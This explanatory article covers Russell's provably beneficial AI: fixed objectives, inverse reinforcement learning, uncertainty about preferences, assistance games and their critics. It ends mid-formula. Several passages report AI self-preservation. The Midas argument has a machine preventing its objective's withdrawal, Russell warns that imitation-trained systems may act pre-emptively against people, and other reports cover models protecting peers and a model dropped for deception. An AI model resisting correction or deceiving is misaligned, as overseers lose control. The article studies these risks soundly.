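# Provably beneficial AI: learning what people want from what they do, and the objections

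## Background: fixed objectives, preferences and behaviour

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that aims to build machines that serve human preferences. It is led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The machines start out uncertain what people's preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. "Provably" refers to a theorem showing that, under stated assumptions, people can expect to be no worse off with such a machine than without it. Critics doubt that behaviour reveals enough about what people prefer, and some doubt that preferences are the right thing to serve.

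### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A navigation program, for example, gets a map and a cost for each road, and finds the route with the lowest total cost. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea back to Aristotle, who thought that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. Other fields use the same approach. Control engineers minimise costs, statisticians minimise losses and economists maximise utility or welfare, and in each case someone defines the quantity beforehand. The approach has worked very well where the objective is easy to state. In chess the only objective is to win, and IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

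Outside board games, objectives tend to be incomplete. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and a god grants the wish exactly as he worded it, so his food and drink turn to gold too. Midas did want gold, but he left out everything else he wanted, most of which he would never have thought to mention. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk, Russell pairs the myth with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

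Under the standard model, a more intelligent machine does more harm with a bad objective. Suppose Midas's wish gives weight to gold and none to meals. Trading a meal for a grain of gold then counts as an improvement, even if it is the last meal in the kingdom. A weak power that gilds one pebble a day can make few such trades, so it does little damage, and Midas has years to notice the problem and ask for the wish to be undone. A strong power makes every available trade within hours, which leaves him little time to do either.

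A machine that can foresee Midas withdrawing his wish also scores better by preventing him, since withdrawal would mean less gold. Russell argues that staying in operation and acquiring more resources improve the odds of achieving almost any goal, so nobody has to program in a survival instinct. Knowing that kings need to eat would not change the machine's behaviour, because its objective doesn't include what kings need. The argument assumes that the machine really maximises the objective it was given. On that assumption, the catastrophe Russell describes requires only high competence and people who cannot state their preferences completely, not malice or machine consciousness. He keeps the standard model as a special case for tasks where people can state their preferences completely.

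### Some terms

A few definitions will do for most of the technical argument, and a taxi can illustrate them.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a drive takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes when there is an accident, its expected time is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes.

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is, such as the fare minus a penny for every second the passenger waits.

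In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A driver's policy might include stopping at red lights and taking the ring road after four o'clock. Reinforcement learning, one of the main techniques of the standard model, takes a reward function and searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

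A person's preferences are their ranking of possible futures, taking into account everything they care about. A passenger who wants to arrive on time may still prefer arriving late to having the driver knock down a cyclist.

Russell's technical phrase is "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of futures with a probability attached to each. The phrase comes from work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. They showed that if a person's ranking of lotteries meets certain conditions, one being that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, then numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that ranking the lotteries by expected value gives the same order. This is why researchers move freely between rankings and reward functions. But a given reward function can cover far less than a person's ranking does. The taxi company's reward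 function covers fares and waiting times but omits the cyclist, whom the passenger's ranking includes. Midas's wish similarly left out things he cared about.

A machine that does not know someone's preferences can assign probabilities to them. Its prior is the probabilities it starts with, and its posterior is the probabilities it has after seeing evidence. Suppose a machine starts with equal probabilities that Ana prefers coffee and that she prefers tea. It also assumes that a coffee-lover orders coffee 90% of the time and a tea-lover 20% of the time. If Ana orders coffee, that order is 4.5 times as likely from a coffee-lover as from a tea-lover, so the odds that she prefers coffee rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 82%. A second coffee order multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and raises the probability to about 95%.

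The calculation can fail in two ways. First, if the prior gives a preference a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Second, the 90% and 20% come from the machine's assumptions about how people choose, not from Ana's orders. If those figures are wrong, the machine can assign a very high probability to a false conclusion.

### Revealed preference and Sen's doubts

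Economists inferred preferences from choices long before computer scientists did. In the nineteenth century, economists had mostly explained choice by the pursuit of pleasure, which nobody could measure. Vilfredo Pareto therefore argued in the early 1900s that economics should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Under this theory of revealed preference, a shopper who takes X when Y is also on offer reveals that they consider X at least as good as Y. A consistency condition requires that someone who takes X and leaves Y does not take Y and leave X on another occasion when both are available. An economist can construct a ranking from choices that pass such tests without asking the shopper anything.

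The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought it too hasty to infer people's preferences from their choices alone. He argued this at length in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) and summarised the objection in *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977). He wrote that the approach presumes too little, because choices are not the only evidence about what people prefer, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

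Sen's sharper complaint was that defining preferences by choice is circular, because preferences are supposed to explain behaviour. In what he called "this enchanted world of definitions", a single-minded egoist, a raving altruist and a class-conscious militant all appear to maximise their own utility, provided each is consistent. He conceded to Samuelson that the theory is not empty, since people might fail the consistency tests. But the tests are hard to run outside a laboratory. Someone who orders tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may be inconsistent, may like variety, or may have stopped liking tea.

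Even a sensible person can fail these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a later point of Sen's with a dinner guest, Erna, who can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She seems to prefer nothing to an apple in one case and an apple to nothing in the other, depending on the presence of a fruit she doesn't pick. She likes apples but dislikes being the guest who empties the bowl, and an observer who records her options only as "apple" and "nothing" misses this. In a companion example, a visitor stays when the host offers tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the host from the offer.

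Later in *Rational Fools*, Sen asked whether one ordering can represent a person's interests and welfare, sum up their idea of what ought to be done, and describe their actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* by Hédoin discusses defenders of the theory, whom he calls neo-Samuelsonians, who hold that Sen's arguments do it no harm. Some economists who read revealed preference this way say that it describes patterns in choices and makes no claim about mental processes. That may well be a good defence of economics, but it doesn't help someone building a machine to give people what they want, because the builder needs whatever lies behind the pattern. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* draws a related point from Sen, that saying behaviour reveals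 a preference already assumes there is something inside the person to reveal. Whether a given act expresses or conceals it is then a question of fact.

Like Sen, Russell holds that preferences are in people and that behaviour is evidence of them. He counts nearly everything a person does as behaviour, including speech, commands, permissions and inaction, along with the artefacts and social structures people have made, so the charge of presuming too little hardly applies to him. The charge of presuming too much is harder to dismiss. Preferences in his sense cover everything a person cares about, including other people, so satisfying them need not leave that person better off, and a machine watching Erna would still have to work out that she likes apples.

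### From a 1998 paper to *Human Compatible*

Russell had helped to teach the standard model to the field, as co-author with Peter Norvig of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. His alternative grew out of a short 1998 paper, "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments". Reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for behaviour that earns them. Russell posed the opposite problem, now called inverse reinforcement learning, of finding the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The motive was partly scientific, since nobody can directly observe the reward function of an animal or a person, and partly practical. Russell pointed out that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. For example, a London taxi driver who moved to Paris would be in danger if he kept driving on the left, but could keep the aim of getting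 passengers home quickly and safely.

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem mathematically. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, described the set of all reward functions that would make it so, and derived three algorithms for choosing one. Two of these require the agent's complete policy, and the third works from a limited sample of its behaviour. The set is very large, and it includes a reward of zero for everything, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. They offered this rule as a natural heuristic. It selects a reward function, but the observed behaviour provides no evidence that it is the right one.

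In 2016, Russell and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to pursue this work. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million for it over five years. Also in 2016, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published the model now known as the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. In slides from the centre's early days, Russell stated the theorem he wanted to prove, that the human is provably better off with the robot, and proposed to move the theory "gradually towards reality". He also listed, as reasons for working hard, that humans are nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited and unlike one another. Much of the later criticism of the programme concerned these same problems.

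Russell's book *Human Compatible* brought the programme to general readers in 2019. It rests on three principles for designers, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

### Copying, predicting and inferring

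"Learning from human behaviour" can mean copying it, predicting it, or inferring preferences from it, and many arguments about the programme confuse these meanings. Russell distinguishes them with a chess example in which a machine watches a player make a move that leads to a forced loss.

A machine that copies a person will make the same move that person made in the same position. Copying is often reasonable. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lecture slides from Brown University, notes that some skills are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and asks what exactly a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. But a machine that copies a person's skill also copies their mistakes.

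A machine that predicts behaviour will forecast the player's losing move, perhaps very accurately, but need not make the move itself. A forecast is enough for someone selling advertisements or playing against this person for money. The forecast does not show whether the move was good for the player, and the machine can produce it without representing the player as wanting anything.

A machine that infers preferences tries to work out what a person wants so that it can help. Success at another task, such as copying the person's behaviour, does not show that it has done this. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved this for copying in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm uses inverse reinforcement learning to produce a policy that performs nearly as well as a human expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, but it may never recover that function.

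Inferring preferences from behaviour also carries a risk. If a machine assumes that people choose perfectly and sees a player make a losing move, it would naturally conclude that the player wanted to lose, and a helpful machine would then help the player lose. To infer that the player wanted to win but overlooked a threat, the machine needs a model of how people with limited time and foresight choose their moves.

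## The case for machines that are unsure what people want

A machine that infers people's preferences from their behaviour can never learn them completely. People change, they have preferences about situations they have not yet faced, and nobody could list everything they care about. Russell therefore proposes designing machines to operate with some uncertainty about what people want.

Stuart Russell thinks the field went wrong when it applied its definition of human intelligence to machines. People act intelligently when their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and they are entitled to pursue those objectives. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines are not entitled to pursue their own objectives and should pursue people's instead, even though they cannot look up what those are.

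### Three principles for designers

Russell's first principle is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." He compares designing such a machine with the problem in economics of getting an employee, who also wants money and free evenings, to act in the employer's interest. A machine built on the first principle would have no interests of its own, and would maintain itself only as far as that helped people. The principle also rules out substitutes for preferences, such as sales or clicks, however closely they usually track what people want.

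According to an article on Pocketmags, the idea came to Russell while he was listening to music, and he first thought the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". He later framed it in terms of preferences, which cover more than experience. Someone may want a forest to outlive them, for example, although they will never experience whether it does.

The second principle is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This rules out the fixed objective of the standard model, however long and careful. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine (2020) that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car stopped because its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects. They could add an exception for plastic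 bags, but other cases would need exceptions too. A car built on the second principle would treat the instruction as strong evidence of what people want on the road, and honking from the drivers behind it as further evidence.

The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." This rules out designers writing in their own account of what is good for people, and machines working one out from first principles. The word "ultimate" leaves room for indirect sources. A machine may learn about grief from novels, for example, because writing a novel is also human behaviour.

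Russell addresses all three principles to the people who create AI systems, whereas the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories are built into the robots' brains and must be obeyed. A line of code telling a machine to satisfy human preferences would achieve nothing by itself, because the machine would still need a definition of a preference and an account of how preferences show up in what people do. Designers follow the principles by giving the machine a prior over possible reward functions, a model of how human behaviour depends on them, and a way of choosing actions based on both. The text of the principles need not appear in the machine.

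### Why the uncertainty has to last

Since the 1980s, AI researchers have built systems that are uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions. Russell finds it odd that they mostly kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. For example, a program that recommends medical treatments has to serve patients, relatives, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows at the outset what all of them prefer in a given case.

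Russell accepts a mathematical argument for ignoring this kind of uncertainty when a machine can learn nothing more about what people want. Suppose such a machine is tending a garden and deciding whether to cut down a pear tree that shades the kitchen. It assigns an 80% probability that the owner would be glad of the light and a 20% probability that she loves the tree. Felling the tree is worth 10 to her in the first case and −30 in the second, and leaving it alone is worth 0 in both. Felling therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. This is more than 0, so the machine cuts down the tree.

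A machine with no uncertainty, whose programmer had simply written "felling this tree is worth 2", would do exactly the same. This holds in general. Write θ for one possible set of preferences, P(θ) for its probability, and U(a, θ) for the value of action a to someone with those preferences. The average

Ū(a) = Σ P(θ) × U(a, θ)

gives each action a single number, so it is itself a reward function. A machine that maximises it is a standard-model machine, and the uncertainty has disappeared into the average.

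Now suppose the machine can ask the owner first, but bothering her subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. It will fell the tree only if she says yes, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7, compared with 2 for felling the tree at once. For the machine with the fixed value, asking is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, because no answer could change its objective, so it fells the tree without asking. The two machines behaved identically when no evidence was available, but now they behave differently. This is why Russell says that averaging is invalid when more evidence about the objective can arrive. He says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is operating.

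Learning about people before release is therefore not enough. If a company studied its customers for ten years and installed the results as a fixed reward function, it would still have built a standard-model machine, though one with a well-researched objective.

By the same sums, asking is better than felling as long as the probability that the owner loves the tree is above 1 in 30, the point at which the expected loss from a wrong felling equals the loss from asking. Below that, the machine fells the tree without asking. That is reasonable if the probability is sound, since owners don't want to be asked about every weed. But if the machine has become confident through a bad prior or a poor model of people, it will cut down a tree she loves without checking. The word "initially" in the second principle is a little misleading, because Russell's argument holds only if the machine stays uncertain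 for as long as evidence could still change what it ought to do.

At an Oxford colloquium on 27 February 2025, Russell described how he expects a machine that is unsure what people want to behave. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, it would ask questions and seek permission before changing the world in ways people might dislike. If it acts in front of someone who could switch it off and that person does nothing, it gains some evidence that the action was acceptable. Similar reasoning gives the machine a motive to accept being switched off, but only under certain conditions. Russell also expects it to leave alone things whose value it does not know, and to favour actions that widen people's options when it knows nothing about their preferences.

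### Values, preferences and moral dilemmas

The question Russell hears most often is whose values he means to put into the machine. One critic asked what gave Western, well-off, white male scientists the right to decide. Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*, made a version of this complaint, writing that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples and treating this as a difficulty for aligning AI with human values. Russell replied, in an answer Gardels printed in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in the field believed in one universal set of values to install.

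Russell blames the word "values" for the confusion. In ordinary speech, values are what people turn to in a moral dilemma. In economics and AI, value means the desirability of "anything from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense and prefers to talk of "preferences", which sounds less like morality. He warns against installing values in machines, because getting them exactly right is so hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic.

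*Human Compatible* proposes a separate model for each person instead of one value system. Each model would predict which life that person would prefer, with the prediction treated as uncertain and incomplete. Russell thought billions of models was a modest request, since Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. The comparison shows that a company can store that many models, but it is less reassuring about their contents, because a profile good enough for selling advertisements can contain very little about which life its owner would prefer.

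Russell also denies that machines need "ethics" to settle moral dilemmas. He argues that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so a machine could settle most of them the wrong way without catastrophe, whereas the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. As a statement of priorities, this is hard to fault. But a machine that acts for many people will face questions of fairness every day, and it will have to answer them even when no lives are at stake.

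In his reply to Gardels, Russell describes a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If an action affects only Chinese people, he says, the machine's choice will reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and if it affects only Americans, their supposed individualism. When an action affects both and they disagree, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations or God. This answers the charge that he would impose one culture's tastes on everyone, but adding up utilities is a disputed moral position. Russell does not seem content with a plain sum either. In the same exchange he says that a person's right to life beats someone else's religious reason for killing them "every time", and a sum would not guarantee this if there were enough believers. The critic who asked who decides could fairly ask again who decides the rule for combining preferences.

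### Evidence, and models that copy

Another misreading is that a machine that learns from human behaviour will end up behaving like humans. Russell replies in *Human Compatible* that criminologists do not become criminals. He describes an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that copied him would take bribes, but one that treated his conduct as evidence of what he wants would learn that he badly wants his children to do well, and would look for a way to help that harms nobody. The example favours Russell's argument because the official has a decent motive that the machine can serve by other means.

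The difference matters even when nothing is wrong with the behaviour. If Ana makes coffee every morning, a useful machine learns to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself. She may also act differently because the machine is there. On its first day she might open every cupboard to show it where things are, which she would never do alone. A machine that took this as a demonstration of the best way to make coffee would open every cupboard each morning. In an assistance game, the machine can use the fact that she knows it is watching to conclude that she was teaching it. Russell describes this two-way relationship as the main difference between assistance games and inverse reinforcement learning, where the person behaves as if nobody were there.

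In November 2026 he used the distinction to criticize current AI systems, which developers train on enormous amounts of human writing. At a summit in Delhi he argued that such systems could learn self-preservation from this data and could take "pre-emptive" action against people, as Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reports. In his older argument, a machine protects itself only as a means to its objective. In this one, it learns self-preservation as a goal directly from human writing, because people generally try to stay alive and their writing often reflects this.

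Some research offers tentative support for this. Fortune (2026) describes work by University of California researchers on "peer preservation", in which AI models act to protect other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be following patterns in human data, where people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. However, protecting others is different from protecting oneself. Developers also usually follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell which part of the training is responsible.

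Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, take the opposite view of imitation. They examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans could threaten human extinction, and conclude that all six are flawed. One is the argument from deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while concealing another goal. Russell's worry arises when imitation succeeds, even without a concealed goal, because the person the machine imitates would object to being switched off. The danger depends on how far the machine's abilities exceed those of the people it learned from, since an ordinary person can do only so much to avoid death.

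### What Russell leaves unsolved

Russell's proposal is easy to state, and the magazine Air Mail, introducing his views, described it as a relatively straightforward change in approach. Carrying it out would mean rebuilding search, game playing, planning and the other branches of AI without the assumption of a known objective. Russell is open about how much else is missing.

People are irrational in that their actions do not reliably reflect their preferences. Besides blunders like the losing chess move, Russell points to how people cope with limited brains. Someone writing an essay commits to the essay, then to the introduction, then to a sentence, instead of comparing every possible sequence of words. At each level, they mostly take the level above as settled. To understand a keystroke, a machine probably has to know a good deal about these layers of commitment. A man who drives carefully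 and efficiently to the wrong airport has made one high-level mistake, in his choice of destination, and a machine that looked only at his driving would not detect it.

More problems arise when a machine has to consider more than one person. Cheng reports that Russell asked at Oxford whether a machine should attend to the preferences of its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted combination, and how much weight future generations should get. His list of open problems also includes how to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and how to treat people who want things only because others lack them or who wish others harm.

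Preferences also change, and Russell has trouble explaining how a rational person could let them. Someone who now cares about keeping the family farm has a reason to avoid experiences that would make them stop caring, because their later self would probably sell it. Yet a newborn has almost none of an adult's preferences, so everyone must acquire them. Russell suspects that children do something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing the preferences that would explain how the people around them behave. Because preferences change, it is unclear whether a machine should serve the ones a person has now, the ones they will have a decade or so later, or some average. Worse, the machine might satisfy people's preferences by gradually making them easier to satisfy, which the first principle, taken literally, does not forbid. At the colloquium Russell asked whether machines should respect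 preferences that other people have already manipulated for their own benefit, and the write-up records no answer.

Even a complete theory would constrain only those who chose to use it. Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcing standards than about agreeing on them, and points to the poor record of controlling malicious software. He also worries about well-meaning users. If people were growing feeble from having everything done for them, a beneficial machine might do less so that they had to exert themselves. But people find exertion tiring, so they might build machines that help a little more than the beneficial machine would.

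### Alignment and certification in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Its tests had shown that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, in which Russell commented, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that Russell had used the term "alignment" since 2014 and now regretted it. People take it to mean building machines that match humans perfectly and know exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He also thought it wrong to treat alignment as a single step after which a system can run on its own.

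This is close to what the founder of a centre for human-compatible AI had been arguing all along, though it may sound like a retreat. A machine that knew exactly what people wanted would have no use for the second principle, and "provably beneficial" does not mean that the machine has perfect knowledge. The owner of the pear tree can expect to be no worse off with a machine that is unsure about the tree, provided the machine asks and its probabilities are reasonable.

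A month earlier, Russell had replied in *The Guardian* to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and set out what he wants from governments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Russell objected that this starts from the schedule. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises his article as saying that a new aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared starting from the schedule to Boeing bringing out a new aircraft every year and hoping to have finished the tests in time. Russell acknowledged that he and Amodei partly agree, since Amodei also wants models above a given level of capability to have safety certificates.

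Russell would accept at most about a one-in-100-million chance per year of losing control of superintelligent systems. He says that some company leaders put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Even spread evenly over a century, a one-in-ten risk would be about one in a thousand per year, which is 100,000 times his limit.

No regulator could check such a figure by trial alone. If a thousand independent systems each ran for a year without an accident, that would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk for each was below about three in a thousand. Getting down to one in 100 million would take some 300 million system-years without an accident, and people might not survive an accident if one happened. The regulator would have to reason from the design, which helps explain why Russell pairs certification with mathematical guarantees. At Oxford he asked for systems made from "semantically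 rigorous representations", parts with a definite meaning that people can reason about, instead of "a giant black box". For a machine that serves preferences, the reasoning would also have to include a model of how people's actions depend on what they want.

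## How a machine infers preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the calculation from Ana's coffee order to a set of candidate reward functions. The machine multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that someone with that reward function would behave as observed, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

In Ana's case, the probabilities of the behaviour were assumed. Nobody could write down a probability for every choice a person might face, so researchers model how people choose with a formula that calculates these probabilities from the rewards.

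### Noisy rationality

One common assumption is noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the probability that someone with reward function r picks option c as

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the options c′ the person could have picked. The probability of an option is therefore proportional to exp(β × its reward). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

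Suppose Ana can have coffee or tea. Hypothesis 1 gives coffee a reward of 1 and tea a reward of 0, and hypothesis 2 gives the reverse. The machine starts with even odds and assumes β = 2. Under hypothesis 1, she picks coffee with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. Under hypothesis 2, the probability is about 12%. If she picks coffee, the odds on hypothesis 1 rise to 7.39:1, a probability of about 88%. If she picks coffee again, the odds are multiplied by 7.39 again, to about 54.6:1, or 98%. If she then picks tea, the odds fall back to 7.39:1.

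A machine that assumed perfect rationality would be certain after one coffee. It could not then explain the tea, because under either hypothesis a perfectly rational person would never pick both. With β = 0.5, one coffee would raise the probability only to 62%. The inference therefore depends heavily on β, but the machine cannot determine β from Ana's choices alone. Only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula, so someone with β = 2 and a reward gap of 1 chooses exactly like someone with β = 1 and a gap of 2.

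Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential formula. Suppose a designer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice consistent with that average, the formula describes the one that assumes the least about anything else. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. This argument is a good reason to use the formula when little else is known, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way, and many human biases are systematic rather than random.

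When rewards arrive after several steps, as when Ana walks to a café, the formula uses the total reward she can expect after each action instead of the immediate reward. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms assume that people act optimally, are noisily rational, or follow causal entropy maximisation, a close variant of noisy rationality in which people also gain from keeping their choices varied.

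The designer also has to decide what options the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour count as evidence once the designer has listed the options and worked out what each would mean for the robot. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching it off corresponds to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it on corresponds to its full planned path. The robot can therefore infer that its plan was probably worse than stopping. A sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own, but the robot can work out which paths fit it and treat the speaker as having chosen those paths over others.

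This gives a technical meaning to Russell's broad definition of behaviour, which includes speech and inaction. It also shows where errors can enter, because the options are often implicit and a machine that gets them wrong will draw the wrong conclusion, as it would with Erna and the last apple.

The set of options also determines how much a machine can learn from one observation. In one illustration, a person is given two routes to the same goal and prefers the one that goes round a rug to the one that crosses it. The robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates a route, they implicitly reject every other path, including those that never reach the goal, so the robot also learns that the goal is good.

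### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem "degeneracy". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the condition that a reward function must meet to explain optimal behaviour. Label the action the person takes in each situation as action 1. Then for every other action a,

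(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each situation, P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under each action, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person should expect from each situation if they keep acting as observed. The condition requires that no other action would, on average, lead to a better situation than the one they took.

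Any reward that is the same in every situation, such as zero everywhere, meets this condition whatever the person does. If a reward function meets the condition, so does double that function, and the sum of any two that meet it does too. However long the machine observes the same behaviour, it cannot rule out any of these reward functions.

Noise in Ana's choices helps the machine rule out some possible rewards. If all rewards were zero, a noisily rational Ana would pick coffee half the time, so a long record of picking it 88% of the time rules that out. But adding the same number to every option's reward doesn't change how often she picks each one, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels. Ana chooses the same way if coffee is worth 11 and tea 10 as she does if coffee is worth −9 and tea −10. The machine cannot tell whether she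 loves both drinks or would rather have neither until it observes her choosing when she can also have nothing.

Longer sequences of behaviour leave more unknowns, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In a house with 10 rooms and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in a room must add up to one, so even a perfect record of behaviour gives only 3 independent numbers per room, or 30 in all. This leaves 10 unknowns, one for each room. Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the difficulty of separating immediate rewards from future ones. If Ana walks to the kitchen every morning, she may enjoy being there or may only be going to get coffee.

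Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. It might give Ana a bonus of 3 whenever she enters the kitchen and take 3 away whenever she leaves, with a small correction for discounting. The two cancel over any round trip, so she has no reason to act differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to continuous situations and actions, and confirms that behaviour in one fixed environment identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes in the rewards for things the person never does.

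How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the machine will use the reward function it infers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) found that for most kinds of data the ambiguity does no harm if the machine only needs the best policy for the environment where it learned, because the reward functions it cannot tell apart lead to the same best actions there.

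Reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another. Imagine that Ana's café serves her coffee hot half the time and lukewarm the other half, and that she drinks it either way. She might value hot and lukewarm coffee at 1 each, hot at 2 and lukewarm at 0, or hot at −1 and lukewarm at 3. In every case an order is worth 1 on average, so her orders would look the same. A machine at home that can control the temperature would serve hot coffee under the second reward function and lukewarm under the third. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for reward functions that depend on what happens after an action as well as on the action itself. If the new environment responds differently to an action, the learned reward for that action could be anything.

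A sensible prior would favour hot coffee. But if two reward functions make the observed behaviour equally probable, the update leaves their relative odds unchanged, so only the prior can lead the machine to favour one over the other.

Watching Ana somewhere else can help. If she also visits a café where nine coffees in ten are hot, the machine can compare how often she orders in each place and work out the two values separately. Cao and colleagues proved that, for noisy choosers of the causal-entropy kind, observations from sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant. Observations of the same person with two different discount factors can do the same, though that would be hard to arrange.

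Mistakes can also be useful evidence. If Ana always picks coffee over tea and tea over water, the machine learns the order but not the size of the gaps, so it cannot tell whether she would prefer tea for certain or a coin toss between coffee and water. If she picks coffee over tea 88% of the time and tea over water 55% of the time, then with β = 2 the first gap is about 1 and the second about 0.1, so she should prefer the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more than perfect ones. They also warn that this depends on the exact form of the noise. The machine infers the gaps from how often Ana errs, so it will get them wrong if her errors follow a different pattern from the one it assumes.

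### The assistance game

In all these examples the person acts as though no machine were watching. The assistance game drops that assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it with these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴹ, the actions available to the person and to the machine.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴹ), the probability that the next state is s′ if the players take actions aᴴ and aᴹ in state s.
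- Θ, the possible values of a hidden parameter θ that represents the person's preferences.
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and preferences.
- γ, the discount factor.

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ according to P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person learns θ. At each step both see the current state, act, and see what the other did. The machine's policy πᴹ can depend on the states and actions so far, while the person's policy πᴴ can also depend on θ. The two aim to maximise their joint expected return,

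J(πᴴ, πᴹ) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴹₜ; θ)],

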